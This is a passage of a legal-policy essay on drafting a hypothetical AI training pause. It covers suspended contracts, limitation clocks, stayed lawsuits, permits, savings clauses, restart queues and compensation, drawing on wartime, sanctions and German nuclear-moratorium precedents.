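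Suspending rent would relieve that pressure, but an owner with no income from its machines would be tempted to rent them to someone who asked for secrecy and paid well. For a fixed pause of 180 days, it would be better to keep the duty to pay and let the developer sublet the machines for lawful work, even if the contract forbids subletting. If the developer sublet them at half price, its loss would fall to about $295 million. Whether the state should compensate it for any of the remaining loss is a separate question from what the contract should require.

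The law should suspend contractual duties that it makes unlawful to perform. It should bar termination until the pause's original end date, then let either side leave on 30 days' notice if Congress extends the pause. Customers that paid in advance for access that the pause delays should be able to wait or take a refund. The law should also state who can recover what under contracts made in breach of the pause, since the parties would otherwise have to guess how a judge will weigh the factors in section 178.

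## Suspended claims and stopped clocks

In the invented example, the pause law stays one customer's damages claim against the developer until 28 August 2027. If Congress had extinguished the claim, the customer would have nothing to take to court when the pause ended. A suspended claim survives, but it can become just as worthless if the deadline for suing passes while the customer waits. Judges developed much of the law on this in cases about creditors whose debtors lived in enemy territory during a war.

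### Debts and contracts in wartime

Before the American Civil War, J. & E. Abbott of New Hampshire had a claim for goods and money against a man named Hanger in Arkansas. Arkansas law gave them three years to sue. They had used more than 18 months by 6 May 1861, when the rebellion closed the state's lawful courts until 1 January 1865. When the Abbotts sued after the war, Hanger replied that their three years had already run out, and the Arkansas statute had no exception for wars.

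In its 1867 term, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Hanger v. Abbott* that the Civil War years did not count towards the time limit for suing, and upheld a judgment of $9,483.26 for the Abbotts. Justice Nathan Clifford reasoned that time limits penalise creditors who neglect their claims, but these creditors had a duty not to sue during the war. Restoring their right without a means of enforcing it would, he wrote, be "a mockery". He also pointed out that Southerners could otherwise have cleared their debts by rebelling and keeping the courts shut until the deadline passed.

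The U.S. Supreme Court soon applied the same rule to the five-year limit on appeals, in *The Protector* (1869), and to the government's own claims against citizens in the South, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Wiley*. But Arkansas's highest court had earlier held that the clock kept running, because judges could not add an exception that the legislature had left out. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Metropolitan National Bank of New York City vs. Gordon* (1872) describes that decision alongside *Hanger*. If a pause law stayed claims but had no rule on deadlines, a customer could cite *Hanger* to argue that the clock had stopped, but the developer would have a respectable argument that it had kept running.

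In wartime, the law treats unfinished contracts more harshly than debts. Rio Tinto, an English mining company, had agreed before 1914 to supply ore to German buyers. If war prevented deliveries, the contracts suspended them until a reasonable time after the war ended. In *Ertel Bieber & Company v Rio Tinto Company* (1918), the House of Lords held that the war had ended the contracts despite this clause, because suspended contracts would still have reserved a British company's ore for German industry. Buyers in a companion appeal, *Dynamit Actien-Gesellschaft (Vormals Alfred Nobel and Co) v Rio Tinto Co Ltd* (1918), argued that German law governed their contract. The judges replied that they would not enforce a contract that offended English public policy, even if German law would have upheld it.

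A year later, in *Fried Krupp Aktiengesellschaft v Orconera Iron Ore Co Ltd* (1919), the House of Lords applied the same rule to a contract with more than half a century left to run. Four ironmasters had set up the Orconera company in 1873, and it had agreed to supply them with ore for 99 years. The Lords held that the war had dissolved the contract with one of them, by then represented by the German firm Krupp. Four years of war would have been a small part of 99, so the length of the interruption alone cannot explain the result.

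English law therefore suspends a claim to money already earned, but ends a contract that would require enemies to keep dealing with each other. With a debt, only payment remains, and the government can hold that back until the war is over. An unfinished contract ties up goods and labour even while it is suspended, which can defeat the purpose of the ban on trading with the enemy.

American courts are more willing to preserve unfinished contracts. Diamond, in *The Effect of War on Pre-Existing Contracts Involving Enemy Nationals* (1944), found that they usually suspend such a contract and end it only if delay would defeat its purpose or if continuing it would interfere with the war. He also noted two cases where judges described a contract as suspended and then declined to revive it. One was *New York Life Insurance Co. v. Statham* (1876), about Southerners who could not pay premiums to a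 Northern life insurer during the Civil War. According to Chest of Books' *Sec 1748 Contracts With Aliens Suspended Or Avoided By Declaration Of War*, the Court held that revival depends on "equity and justice". Families of people who had died would all have wanted to revive their policies, while many healthy people would not have bothered, leaving the insurer with the worst risks. The Court awarded the families what the policies had been worth when the payments stopped.

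### When survival hurts the creditor

The Arab Bank had about £582,000 in a Barclays branch in Jerusalem when the British Mandate in Palestine ended in May 1948 and war broke out. The branch was in the part of the city that Israel held, and Israeli law transferred absentees' property to a custodian, so Barclays paid him the money. The Arab Bank sued in London, arguing that the war had ended its contract with Barclays and given it a new claim to the money, and that the custodian could not reach this claim.

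In *Arab Bank Ltd. v. Barclays Bank (Dominion, Colonial and Overseas)* (1954), the House of Lords held that the war had only suspended the Arab Bank's right to its balance. The debt had survived, so the custodian could take it, and the Arab Bank lost, as JTA's *House of Lords, Highest British Court, Rejects Arab Appeal* reported at the time. Jordan's highest court took a different view and ordered Barclays to pay £6,000 to a refugee whose account Israel had frozen, according to JTA's *Jordan Orders British Bank to Pay Arab Funds Frozen in Israel*.

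A debtor who obeys a freeze in one country may therefore have to pay in another. The AI developer would face a similar risk if it had customers abroad. A French customer could sue in Paris during an American pause, and the judge might hear the case without waiting for Congress to act.

### The claims against Iran

In November 1979, Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Court orders against that property were void without a licence, as they are under today's sanctions rules, and the Treasury could revoke a licence at any time. On 19 December the Treasury confirmed that creditors had a licence to attach Iranian assets, that is, to have a court hold them as security for a possible judgment. Dames & Moore sued the same day, claiming $3,436,694.30 for studying sites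 for a nuclear power plant in Iran, and the court attached the property of several Iranian banks.

Iran released the hostages in January 1981. In return, the United States agreed to end the lawsuits, cancel the attachments and send the claims to a new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Carter revoked the licences and ordered banks to transfer the Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 24 February, President Ronald Reagan issued *Executive Order 12294* (1981), which suspended every claim that a creditor could bring before the tribunal. Dames & Moore had meanwhile won a judgment in the district court. A sale of Iranian property in Washington State was already being advertised when the court halted enforcement, and the firm sued the US government.

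The Supreme Court had little time, because Iran could treat the United States as in breach of the agreement after 19 July. It heard *Dames & Moore v. Regan* on 24 June and decided it eight days later. In its opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), the Court treated the attachments as the easier question. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allowed the President to "nullify" dealings in foreign property. Dames & Moore had obtained its attachments under a revocable licence, so it could not complain when Carter revoked the licence.

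However, the Act did not allow the President to suspend the firm's claim, because a claim that Iran owes money is not a dealing in any particular piece of Iranian property. Justice William Rehnquist found no express authority in any other statute and relied mainly on history. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799. Congress had created a commission in 1949 to distribute the money from such settlements, and it had not objected to this one. It had objected to a 1973 agreement that offered $20.5 million for claims of more than $105 million against Czechoslovakia, and had required a renegotiation.

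Rehnquist also gave weight to what the creditors got in return. They could take their claims to the tribunal, whose awards were secured by a fund that began with $1 billion of Iranian money. If the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a claim, the claim would "revive" and the creditor could pursue it in an American court. This mattered to Dames & Moore because its contract sent unresolved disputes to the courts of Iran, and the agreement kept some contracts of that sort out of the tribunal.

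The Court left open whether suspending the claims took the creditors' property, which would require compensation, but held that cancelling the attachments did not. It gave the same answers in a companion case (U.S. Supreme Court, 1981). Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow. A President who ordered an AI pause could not safely rely on it to suspend a hospital's lawsuit against an American developer, because there would be no foreign government to settle with and no long practice that Congress had accepted. Congress would have to suspend such claims itself.

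Reagan's order is still a useful model for drafting a pause law. It let creditors file a lawsuit during the suspension to meet a deadline, although the lawsuit could go no further. It did not require courts to dismiss cases for inactivity. A claim ended if the tribunal rejected it on the merits, but a successful claim ended only when the creditor had received the full award with interest. An American sued by Iran could still counterclaim. Without a similar exception in a pause law, a developer could sue a customer for unpaid fees while the customer could not counterclaim over a faulty model.

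### Two ways to save a deadline

A legislature can stop the clock for as long as a suspension lasts, or it can give people extra time to sue after the suspension ends. Congress did both in the 1860s. An 1864 statute deducted from the time limit any time when the Civil War had prevented a lawsuit, and an 1867 statute gave people a year to appeal from federal courts whose sessions the war had suspended.

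American bankruptcy law now uses a grace period. Under 11 U.S.C. 108(c), if the deadline for suing a debtor has not passed when the bankruptcy begins, it falls on its ordinary date or 30 days after notice that the bankruptcy stay has ended, whichever is later. Carl Easley, the man with the forklift injury, had these 30 days and missed them. Section 108(c) does not stop the clock by itself. In *Aslanidis v. United States Lines* (1993), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that the provision added the whole length of the stay to the plaintiff's time.

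In India, Section 60(6) of the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code excludes the entire moratorium from the limitation period for lawsuits "by or against" the insolvent company. In *New Delhi Municipal Council v. Minosha India Limited* (2022), Minosha, which had been through insolvency, wanted an arbitrator for its dispute with the council. The council objected that Minosha needed no extra time, because the moratorium had only prevented claims against the company and Minosha could have acted earlier. The Supreme Court of India still excluded the whole moratorium, because the section also covers claims by the company.

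That result makes some sense in insolvency, where an outsider takes over the company and may need months to find out who owes it money. But a pause on AI would leave the developer's managers and lawyers in place. If the developer could sue throughout the pause, the time limits on its own claims should keep running.

The drafter also has to choose words carefully. In March 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York extended the deadlines for lawsuits because of the pandemic. Lawyers then argued about whether his orders had stopped the clock or only moved deadlines that fell during the emergency to its last day. An appeals court held in *Brash v. Richards* (2021) that the orders had stopped the clock.

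### The claim that expires on 1 June

If the invented pause law has no rule on deadlines and the judge refuses to follow *Hanger*, the customer loses its claim on 1 June. If the law has a grace period like the one in section 108(c), the customer can sue until 27 September. If the law stops the clock, the customer keeps the 92 days it had left on 1 March and can sue until 28 November.

The table adds two other claims that the pause law stays. On 1 March, one claimant has four days left and the other has more than seven months.

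| Deadline without a pause | No rule | 30-day grace period | Clock stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2027 | Claim lost on 5 March | 27 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 June 2027 | Claim lost on 1 June | 27 September 2027 | 28 November 2027 |
| 10 October 2027 | 10 October 2027 | 10 October 2027 | 7 April 2028 |

Stopping the clock usually gives claimants more time than the grace period does. But it gives less to the claimant with four days left, who would have only until 1 September to find a lawyer and file. The grace period does not help the claimant whose deadline is 10 October, who had 223 days to sue when the pause began and has 43 when it ends.

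The two methods work better together. When the Supreme Court of India extended deadlines during the pandemic, it excluded the whole period from the count and gave at least 90 days afterwards to people whose time would have run out during it. A pause law could do the same with 30 days: "Time during which this Act prevents a person from suing does not count towards any deadline for suing, and no such deadline falls less than 30 days after the Act ceases to prevent it."

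If the law has no rule, the developer escapes some claims entirely and has a reason to welcome an extension of the pause, much like the debtors Clifford worried about. A grace period lets the developer and its insurers know by 27 September which threatened claims are real. But claimants have to keep lawyers ready for a date that Congress may change, and courts may receive half a year's lawsuits in a month. Stopping the clock burdens claimants least. It burdens defendants for longer, because even a claim that would have expired in 2031 survives an extra 180 days, and they have to keep records until then.

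The parties can sometimes agree on a deadline themselves. In *The Delhi Cloth And General Mills Co. vs Harnam Singh And Others* (Bose, 1955), a judgment of the Supreme Court of India, cloth dealers had fled Lyallpur when the city became part of Pakistan. A mill there owed them about 12,500 rupees, and the provincial government forbade it to pay. In 1950 the mill's owner promised the dealers in writing that the passing of the usual three years would not end their claim. The government then made the mill hand the money to a custodian, and the court held that this payment discharged the debt. The promise protected the dealers against the deadline but not against losing the money. Customers of an AI developer could ask for a similar promise, though a developer that hopes the claim will expire has no reason to give one.

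A law that delays payment should also settle who bears the cost. LexBlog describes an English case in which Iran's defence ministry had won an arbitration against a British state-owned arms supplier. The High Court held that the ministry could not enforce interest for the period when it was under EU sanctions, so the ministry, as creditor, bore the cost of the delay. That may be appropriate for sanctions, which are meant to hurt the creditor, but a customer with a claim against an AI developer has done nothing to deserve it. On a $10 million claim with interest at 8% a year, a 180-day delay costs about $395,000. The developer should pay that, since it had the use of the money.

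### Lawsuits that a pause should leave alone

Stopping the clock prevents only part of the harm that a stay causes. Witnesses still forget things during the stay, and a small business may fail before it gets its money. A legislature should therefore ask why a pause needs to stay lawsuits at all.

A bankruptcy stay keeps creditors from racing each other for property that is not worth enough to pay them all. A pause does not create that problem by itself. Some developers may run short of money while paying for idle machines, but bankruptcy law is already available to them. A customer's claim that a developer overcharged it in 2026 is unrelated to training in 2027, and a court can hear the claim without anyone breaking the pause.

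The pause would conflict with a lawsuit if the customer asked a judge to order the developer to finish and deliver a model. The judge should stay that part of the case and let any claim for money continue. In the invented example, the customer wants damages, so a well-drafted pause law would not stay its claim, and the customer would have to sue by 1 June.

Investors have an even stronger reason to want their lawsuits exempted from a stay. Someone who buys shares in a public offering relying on a misleading prospectus has at most three years from the offering to sue under section 13 of the Securities Act of 1933. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. ANZ Securities* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that courts cannot extend this limit for reasons of fairness. Suppose a developer offered shares on 15 July 2024. If a pause law stayed investors' lawsuits without extending the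 limit, their claims would expire on 15 July 2027, and even a judge who agreed with *Hanger* probably could not extend the deadline.

A pause should not stay claims by people whom existing models have harmed. Families have sued OpenAI in California over suicides that they say ChatGPT encouraged. The state usually gives relatives two years from a death to sue, so the deadline for a death on 15 May 2025 would fall during the hypothetical pause. Making such a family wait would protect the developer from a claim about a product it has already sold, without preventing any dangerous training. It would also delay evidence about how that product fails, which the authority needs when it decides what to allow after the pause.

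A lawsuit need not stop during a pause, though developers may object that the pause keeps them from defending themselves properly. An expert might need to fine-tune a copy of the model to show whether a later safety change would have prevented the harm. An exemption for safety evaluations could cover that test. If the authority considers the test too dangerous, the judge can postpone that evidence and hear the rest.

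Congress might still decide to stay some claims for money, perhaps to give developers time to rearrange their finances. The stay should have its own end date. If it lasted as long as an open-ended pause like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, a customer could regain its right to sue and find that the developer had no money left. A stay of at most 180 days would avoid this even if the pause continued for years. Courts should also be able to take testimony during the stay and order the developer to preserve its records.

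### Patents, licences and regulators

Most patent deadlines should run as usual, because a pause on training does not stop anyone from filing a patent application. In the United States, an inventor who publishes an invention has one year to apply for a patent. A developer that published a new training method on 1 May 2026 would have to apply by 1 May 2027, and its lawyers could do that during the pause. Stopping this clock would help applicants who are slow to file, but it would leave rivals unsure for longer whether they could use the method. It could also mislead inventors who want patents abroad, since Congress cannot extend other countries' deadlines.

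A patent normally ends 20 years after the application, even if the law keeps the owner from selling the product for part of that time. Since 1984, American law has given drug companies back up to five years of the time they lose to testing and official review. A 180-day pause would take up about 2.5% of a patent's term, which hardly justifies a special system for extending patents, though a pause of several years might. Longer patents would help owners but hurt their rivals and customers, who would have lived through the same pause, and customers would pay monopoly prices for longer.

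Licences often set deadlines that a pause would make impossible to meet. Suppose a university gives a start-up the exclusive right to use a patent in an AI model, on condition that the start-up releases the model by 30 June 2027. If the pause forbids the release, the university could cancel the licence and sell it to someone else on 1 July. Adding 180 days would move the deadline to 27 December. The university would wait longer for royalties, but without the extension it would profit from a delay that the start-up could not avoid. The extension should cover only steps that the law forbids, so the start-up would still have to send its annual report and pay its fees on time.

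Whether a pause should stop a regulatory deadline depends on who has to meet it. California requires developers of large models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. That deadline should keep running, because a pause gives developers no reason to report late and the authority most needs the information while it is deciding whether to end the pause. Neighbours' deadlines for challenging a data centre's permit should usually keep running too, because the neighbours can still go to court and the builder needs to know whether its permit is safe from challenge.

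Deadlines for officials can do more harm if they keep running. Suppose a state treats a data centre's application as approved if officials don't answer within 90 days. An application made on 1 February 2027 would be approved automatically on 2 May, even during a pause on such permits. If a 180-day pause stopped the clock on 1 March, officials would have 62 days left when it ended and would have to decide by 29 October. The applicant could wait 180 days longer, but it could use that time to correct its application, and officials could keep reviewing it if the law let them process applications without granting them.

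## Ending the pause

The extended deadlines in the invented example can be calculated only because the pause has a known end date, 28 August 2027. Neither of Sanders's bills sets an end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end its pause when a new department is ready, and S. 4214 would end its moratorium on data centres when Congress passes further laws. A legislature could instead fix a date, or require a regular vote to keep the pause going. If nobody acts, a pause with a fixed date or a renewal vote ends, whereas one that depends on an event or a further statute continues.

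### A fixed date

A fixed end date lets companies plan, but the pause may end before the rules are ready. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It did not renew the ban, so shops could sell the guns again from September 2004.

Federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule, because they have to publish a proposal and answer comments on it. If the hypothetical pause ended after 180 days with no rules in place, developers would resume training under the same law as before the pause. Any company that preferred this outcome would have a reason to slow the rule-making with objections and lawsuits. The pause law can reduce this problem by including a few basic duties, such as notifying the authority of large training runs. These duties would apply until the agency finished its rules.

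### Renewal by vote

Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 was originally set to last one year. Parliament kept extending it, and it expired on 24 February 1946, according to LankaLaw's *The Attorney General v. Francis* (2024). Some wartime rules lasted much longer under other Acts. Hansard (1952) records a House of Lords debate on a long list of them, including rules on burials, patents and the sale of food. Twelve years after the war ended, the Lords considered whether to continue provisions on wheat and land drainage (Hansard, 1957).

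Renewal at least gives critics a regular chance to object. In the 1952 debate, Lord Milner of Leeds tried to remove the regulation on closing highways for opencast coal mining, without opposing the others. But few members will study every item on a long list, so a pause on AI should get a separate vote.

In the United States, renewing a pause would normally require a new statute. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A President who opposed the pause could therefore veto its renewal. Congress can make a veto less likely by putting the renewal in a spending bill that the government needs. Since 1994 it has used annual spending laws to impose and renew a pause on the Interior Department's acceptance of new applications to buy federal land under an 1872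 mining law.

### An event

The US government stopped funding certain experiments in October 2014 because they could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, once it had a new system for reviewing such work. Ending a pause this way means that work restarts only when safeguards are in place, but that can take years, and some conditions are never met. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. The country still has no permanent repository for that waste.

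Stan reports that the condition for ending the AI pause is a fully staffed department. This is a poor test because a large agency almost always has vacancies, and a President who wanted a longer pause could leave senior posts empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and more than 3,500 cases accumulated.

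An official who wanted the pause to end could declare a half-empty department fully staffed and publish brief, vague rules. President Trump, who opposes even milder measures, could end the pause under this bill only after building the regulator, so he would have a reason to build it quickly and badly.

A better condition would name the posts that must be filled, the rules that must be final and the official who certifies both. Companies also need notice of when the pause will end. India's wartime Defence of India Act remained in force for six months after the state of emergency ended on 1 April 1946, so everyone could calculate that it would expire on 30 September, according to LegitQuest's *Rampalsingh And Others v. Emperor*. An AI pause could similarly end 30 days after the official publishes the certificate. The law should also specify whether the pause resumes if a court later strikes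 down the new rules.

### A further statute

The moratorium in S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, would last until Congress passed certain laws, which it may never do. These laws would have to ensure, among other things, that new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, that they receive no government subsidy, and that affected communities can reject them. Legislators would disagree about each of these requirements. Supporters might argue that the industry would help pass the laws because it could not build until Congress acted. Even with the industry's help, 41 senators who favoured the moratorium could block every bill that would end it, and so could a President with enough allies in Congress to sustain a veto.

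Combining these methods works better than relying on one. The hypothetical pause could end on 28 August 2027 unless the authority certified that specified rules were unfinished. If it did, it could extend the pause by up to 180 days, to 24 February 2028. Only a new statute could extend it further. Owners of idle computers would know the longest wait they faced, and the authority would have to explain publicly why it needed more time.

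### Punishing a breach after the pause has ended

Suppose prosecutors charge the developer in October 2027, after the prohibition has expired, with resuming its training run on 10 April. Under the common law, the expiry would defeat the prosecution. After a law expires, courts cannot punish earlier breaches of it unless a statute specially allows them to. Chief Justice John Marshall stated this rule in *Yeaton v. United States* (1809), where a court had condemned a ship under a statute that expired while the case was on appeal. The Supreme Court treated the case as if no court had given a sentence, so the rule applied.

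That rule would make a short pause almost impossible to enforce by criminal law. Prosecutors would have had only 140 days from 10 April to investigate, win a conviction and defeat every appeal. A developer that broke the pause in its last week would face no real risk of criminal punishment.

A savings clause keeps liabilities alive after the law that created them ends. Section 11(3) of Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 provided that the Act's expiry "shall not affect the operation thereof as respects things previously done". Wicks broke a wartime regulation against helping the enemy while the Act was in force, and was convicted after it expired. In *Wicks v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1946), the House of Lords upheld the conviction because the subsection preserved the power to prosecute. Britain's general savings rule at the time covered repealed Acts but not expired ones,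 so Wicks might well have gone free without the subsection.

A legislature can add such a clause late, as long as the law is still in force. India's Governor General added one to the Defence of India Act on 30 March 1946, six months before the Act expired.

The United States has had a general savings clause since 1871, but it did not help prosecutors when Prohibition ended. In June 1933 a grand jury in North Carolina indicted Claude Chambers and Byrum Gibson for conspiring to break the Prohibition law and for possessing and transporting liquor. Chambers pleaded guilty. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed Prohibition on 5 December, the day before Gibson's trial. In *United States v. Chambers* (1934), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution could not continue against either man. Congress could preserve penalties when it repealed its own statutes, but the people had taken away its power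 over the subject by amending the Constitution.

In *Chambers*, the government complained that some offenders would go free while others served sentences for the same crime. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that the Court could not decide the case on public policy. The Court left open what should happen to people whose judgments were already final. A month later, in *Massey v. United States* (1934), it ordered the dismissal of an indictment even though an appeals court had already affirmed the conviction.

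The AI developer could not expect the same result. An AI pause would probably rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which Congress would still have after the pause ended. Congress has also extended the savings clause, which in 1934 mentioned only repeal, to cover expiry. Under 1 U.S.C. 109, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), the expiry of a temporary statute does not cancel a "penalty, forfeiture, or liability" unless that statute expressly says so. The prosecution of October 2027 could therefore go ahead even if the pause law had no savings clause of its own. Under the usual five-year federal time limit, prosecutors would have until May 2032 to charge the last of the forbidden training.

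The same section covers a pause that Congress repeals by a later statute. If a department imposed the pause by order and later lifted it, prosecutors would rely on the statute under which it made the order. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), a company faced charges of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo. The President had lifted the embargo before the indictment, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed because the resolution that made the sales a crime had not expired.

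Congress can still override a savings clause. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out the trespass convictions of Black protesters who had sat at segregated lunch counters, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had since given them a right to be served. A later AI law that only let companies apply for permission to train would not create such a right, so it should not protect the developer.

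Section 109 may not cover everything the authority needs after 28 August. A fine is clearly a penalty, but the developer could argue that an order to delete a model is not, or that inspectors lost their power to enter its buildings when the pause ended. The pause law should therefore state that its end does not affect investigations, deletion orders or the power to set aside licences for earlier breaches.

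### What returns without new action

State laws displaced by a federal law usually take effect again once the federal law is repealed, without the states having to re-enact them. Congress passed a national bankruptcy law in 1867, which put the states' own insolvency laws out of operation, and repealed it in 1878. In *Butler v. Goreley* (1892), the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts's insolvency law, which Congress had suspended but not repealed, had come back into force without the state passing it again. Maine's highest court had reached the same view in 1879. According to CounselStack's *In re Damon*, the Maine court reasoned that the state law must have continued to exist because courts could finish insolvency cases begun under it before the federal law took effect.

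Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts had gone further after an earlier federal bankruptcy law ended, holding that the state law "took effect from its original enactment" (quoted in Midpage's *Lothrop v. Highland Foundry Co*). A state may also pass a law while a federal one still displaces it, as California did in March 1876. In Midpage's *Lewis v. County Clerk*, a litigant argued that the California law could not govern claims that arose before the federal repeal. Courts have generally treated such laws as inoperative only until the federal law ends, but a state can avoid the argument by specifying which earlier events its law covers.

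The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces a provision in a budget bill that the House approved on 22 May 2025. The provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it. Had it passed, those laws would have returned in 2035 under the rule, without another vote, and companies that had ignored them would have had to comply at once. A federal pause that displaces state laws should give companies a month's notice before those laws return.

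A repealed law does not automatically return when the law that replaced it is removed. In the 1940s, an MP asked whether annulling a British wartime regulation would revive the older one it had replaced. According to Hansard's *Defence Regulation Amendments (Revocation)*, the minister Herbert Morrison replied that no new bill was needed to prevent this, because the Interpretation Act 1889 already did. American federal law has a similar rule for statutes. A drafter who wants an old licensing rule to return after the pause should therefore suspend it rather than repeal it.

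What happens to a permit also depends on whether it was suspended or void. A suspended permit becomes usable again when the pause ends, but it may have little time left. A one-year permit that began on 1 January 2027 would have about four months left after 28 August unless the law extended it. A permit that was void because officials issued it during the pause stays void, and the builder has to apply again. Suspended applications should continue from the stage they had reached, with updated information where necessary. If officials sent them back, the applicants would have to start over.

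### The queue and the restart

Work may not resume until months after a pause ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling in May 2010. It lifted the halt on 12 October but did not approve the first new well of the kind it had stopped until 28 February 2011, because companies first had to satisfy new safety rules.

Suppose twelve developers need approval for new training runs and the authority can examine two applications a month. The last developer would wait six months. If it pays $100 million a month to rent machines that sit idle, the wait will cost it about $600 million, so developers will fight over the order of review.

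Ranking applications by filing date encourages companies to file before they are ready. American grid operators long ranked proposed power plants this way. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that by the end of 2023 their queues held projects with about twice the capacity of all existing American plants, and that developers had historically completed only about a fifth of the projects that joined. In response, federal regulators told grid operators in 2023 to study projects in groups and to require larger deposits and better proof of access to land. An AI authority could likewise require a deposit, a contract for computers and a finished safety plan.

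Developers that had filed complete applications before 1 March should keep their places in the queue, since the pause was not their fault. The authority could treat all applications from the first 30 days after the pause as simultaneous and order them by lot, so that nobody gained by filing first. A developer that had broken the pause should go last. Companies should not be able to sell their places, or some would apply only to sell them.

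The authority also has to limit how fast training resumes. Developers can keep buying chips during a pause, and one that doubled its machines could finish 40 days of training in 20. If every developer restarted at full speed, the authority would face many new models at once while its staff were still learning the work. It could cap each developer at 10²⁶ new operations for the first 60 days and test the resulting models before allowing more. Under that cap, the developer in the example could still finish its remaining 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on 7 October if it had obeyed the pause.

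Large developers would reach the cap sooner and complain that their machines were idle again, but they could use the spare capacity to serve customers or run the tests the authority requires. The cap should have its own end date, because otherwise the authority could turn a 180-day pause into a permanent limit without asking Congress.

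## When the pause itself is unlawful, and who bears the loss

A court can also end a pause by deciding that the government had no right to impose it. Companies that stopped work will then want compensation for the time they lost, and companies that carried on will argue that they broke no law. Germany spent ten years on disputes of this kind after it halted its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in 2011.

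### Germany's nuclear moratorium

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later Chancellor Angela Merkel and five state premiers announced that Germany's seven oldest working reactors would shut down during a safety review. The states supervise nuclear plants, so the federal environment ministry asked them to issue the orders and told them what reasons to give. On 18 March Hesse's environment ministry ordered the power company RWE to stop its Biblis A reactor for three months, as the legal scholar Joachim Wieland describes in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*.

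The ministry relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the regulator suspend a plant's operation if it suspects danger. It argued that a suspicion exists whenever officials cannot completely rule out harm. It gave RWE no hearing, saying the company already knew the main points and had commented on them in the media. The Öko-Institut, a research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, thought the orders were probably unlawful because nobody had fully assessed the safety of any of the seven reactors.

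RWE shut the reactor down and sued. According to Power Magazine, it was the only utility to sue. In February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled the order unlawful because the ministry had not given RWE a hearing, had no evidence that anything at Biblis had changed since it licensed the plant, and had not considered whether a shutdown was proportionate. The ministry had also not made its own decision, since its order relied on the federal government and the premiers, who had no power to decide the matter. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeal that December. A builder in Texas could try a similar argument if the state's environmental regulator refused a data centre permit only because Governor Abbott told it to in his letter.

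The rulings allowed the power companies to seek damages. RWE claimed €235 million. E.ON, which had obeyed the orders, sued in 2014 for €382 million over its Isar 1 and Unterweser reactors, as World Nuclear News reported in *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim* (2016). A court in Hanover dismissed the claim because E.ON could have challenged the closures immediately and chose not to, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016). Nuclear Engineering International's *E.ON fail to win compensation for German plant closures* reports that a Bonn court had already rejected a €261 million claim by another utility, EnBW, for the same reason. Section 839 of the German Civil Code bars damages for an official's unlawful act if the injured person deliberately or carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss.

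E.ON answered that a lawsuit would have taken longer than the three months. But in Germany, unlike in many countries, a lawsuit against an official order normally suspends the order until the court decides, unless the authority has declared it immediately enforceable. Wieland notes that Hesse had not done this for Biblis. If the orders against E.ON were the same, it could have kept its reactors running by suing, though that would have been politically difficult. RWE did sue, and it still left Biblis A switched off.

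### What the permanent phase-out cost

That summer the German parliament closed the halted reactors for good and set closing dates for the rest. The companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of the law in December 2016. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court held that the law did not expropriate the companies, because the state closed their plants without acquiring anything. It also held that parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident revealed no new danger in Germany, because legislators may give weight to a change in how the public sees a risky technology. Hesse's ministry had lost partly because it could not point to a new danger, so the same accident justified a statute but not an official's order. If an AI system caused a disaster abroad, an American legislature would likewise have more freedom to respond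 than an official whose power depended on evidence about a particular model.

The companies did win on two points. First, a 2002 phase-out law had allotted each plant an amount of electricity that it could still produce, and the new closing dates left two companies unable to use all of theirs. Second, parliament had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in December 2010, then reversed the extension within months. Companies that had invested in their plants in reliance on the extension, between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, had a right to some settlement for the wasted money, but not to payment for the 12 lost years.

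The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament passed an amendment, but it could take effect only after a European Commission decision that never came. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the court told legislators to start again. The government settled in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, and the companies agreed to drop their lawsuits. Almost all of the money was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce, and the rest was for wasted investments. No court appears to have decided what the original three-month halt cost RWE.

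### The drilling ban that came back

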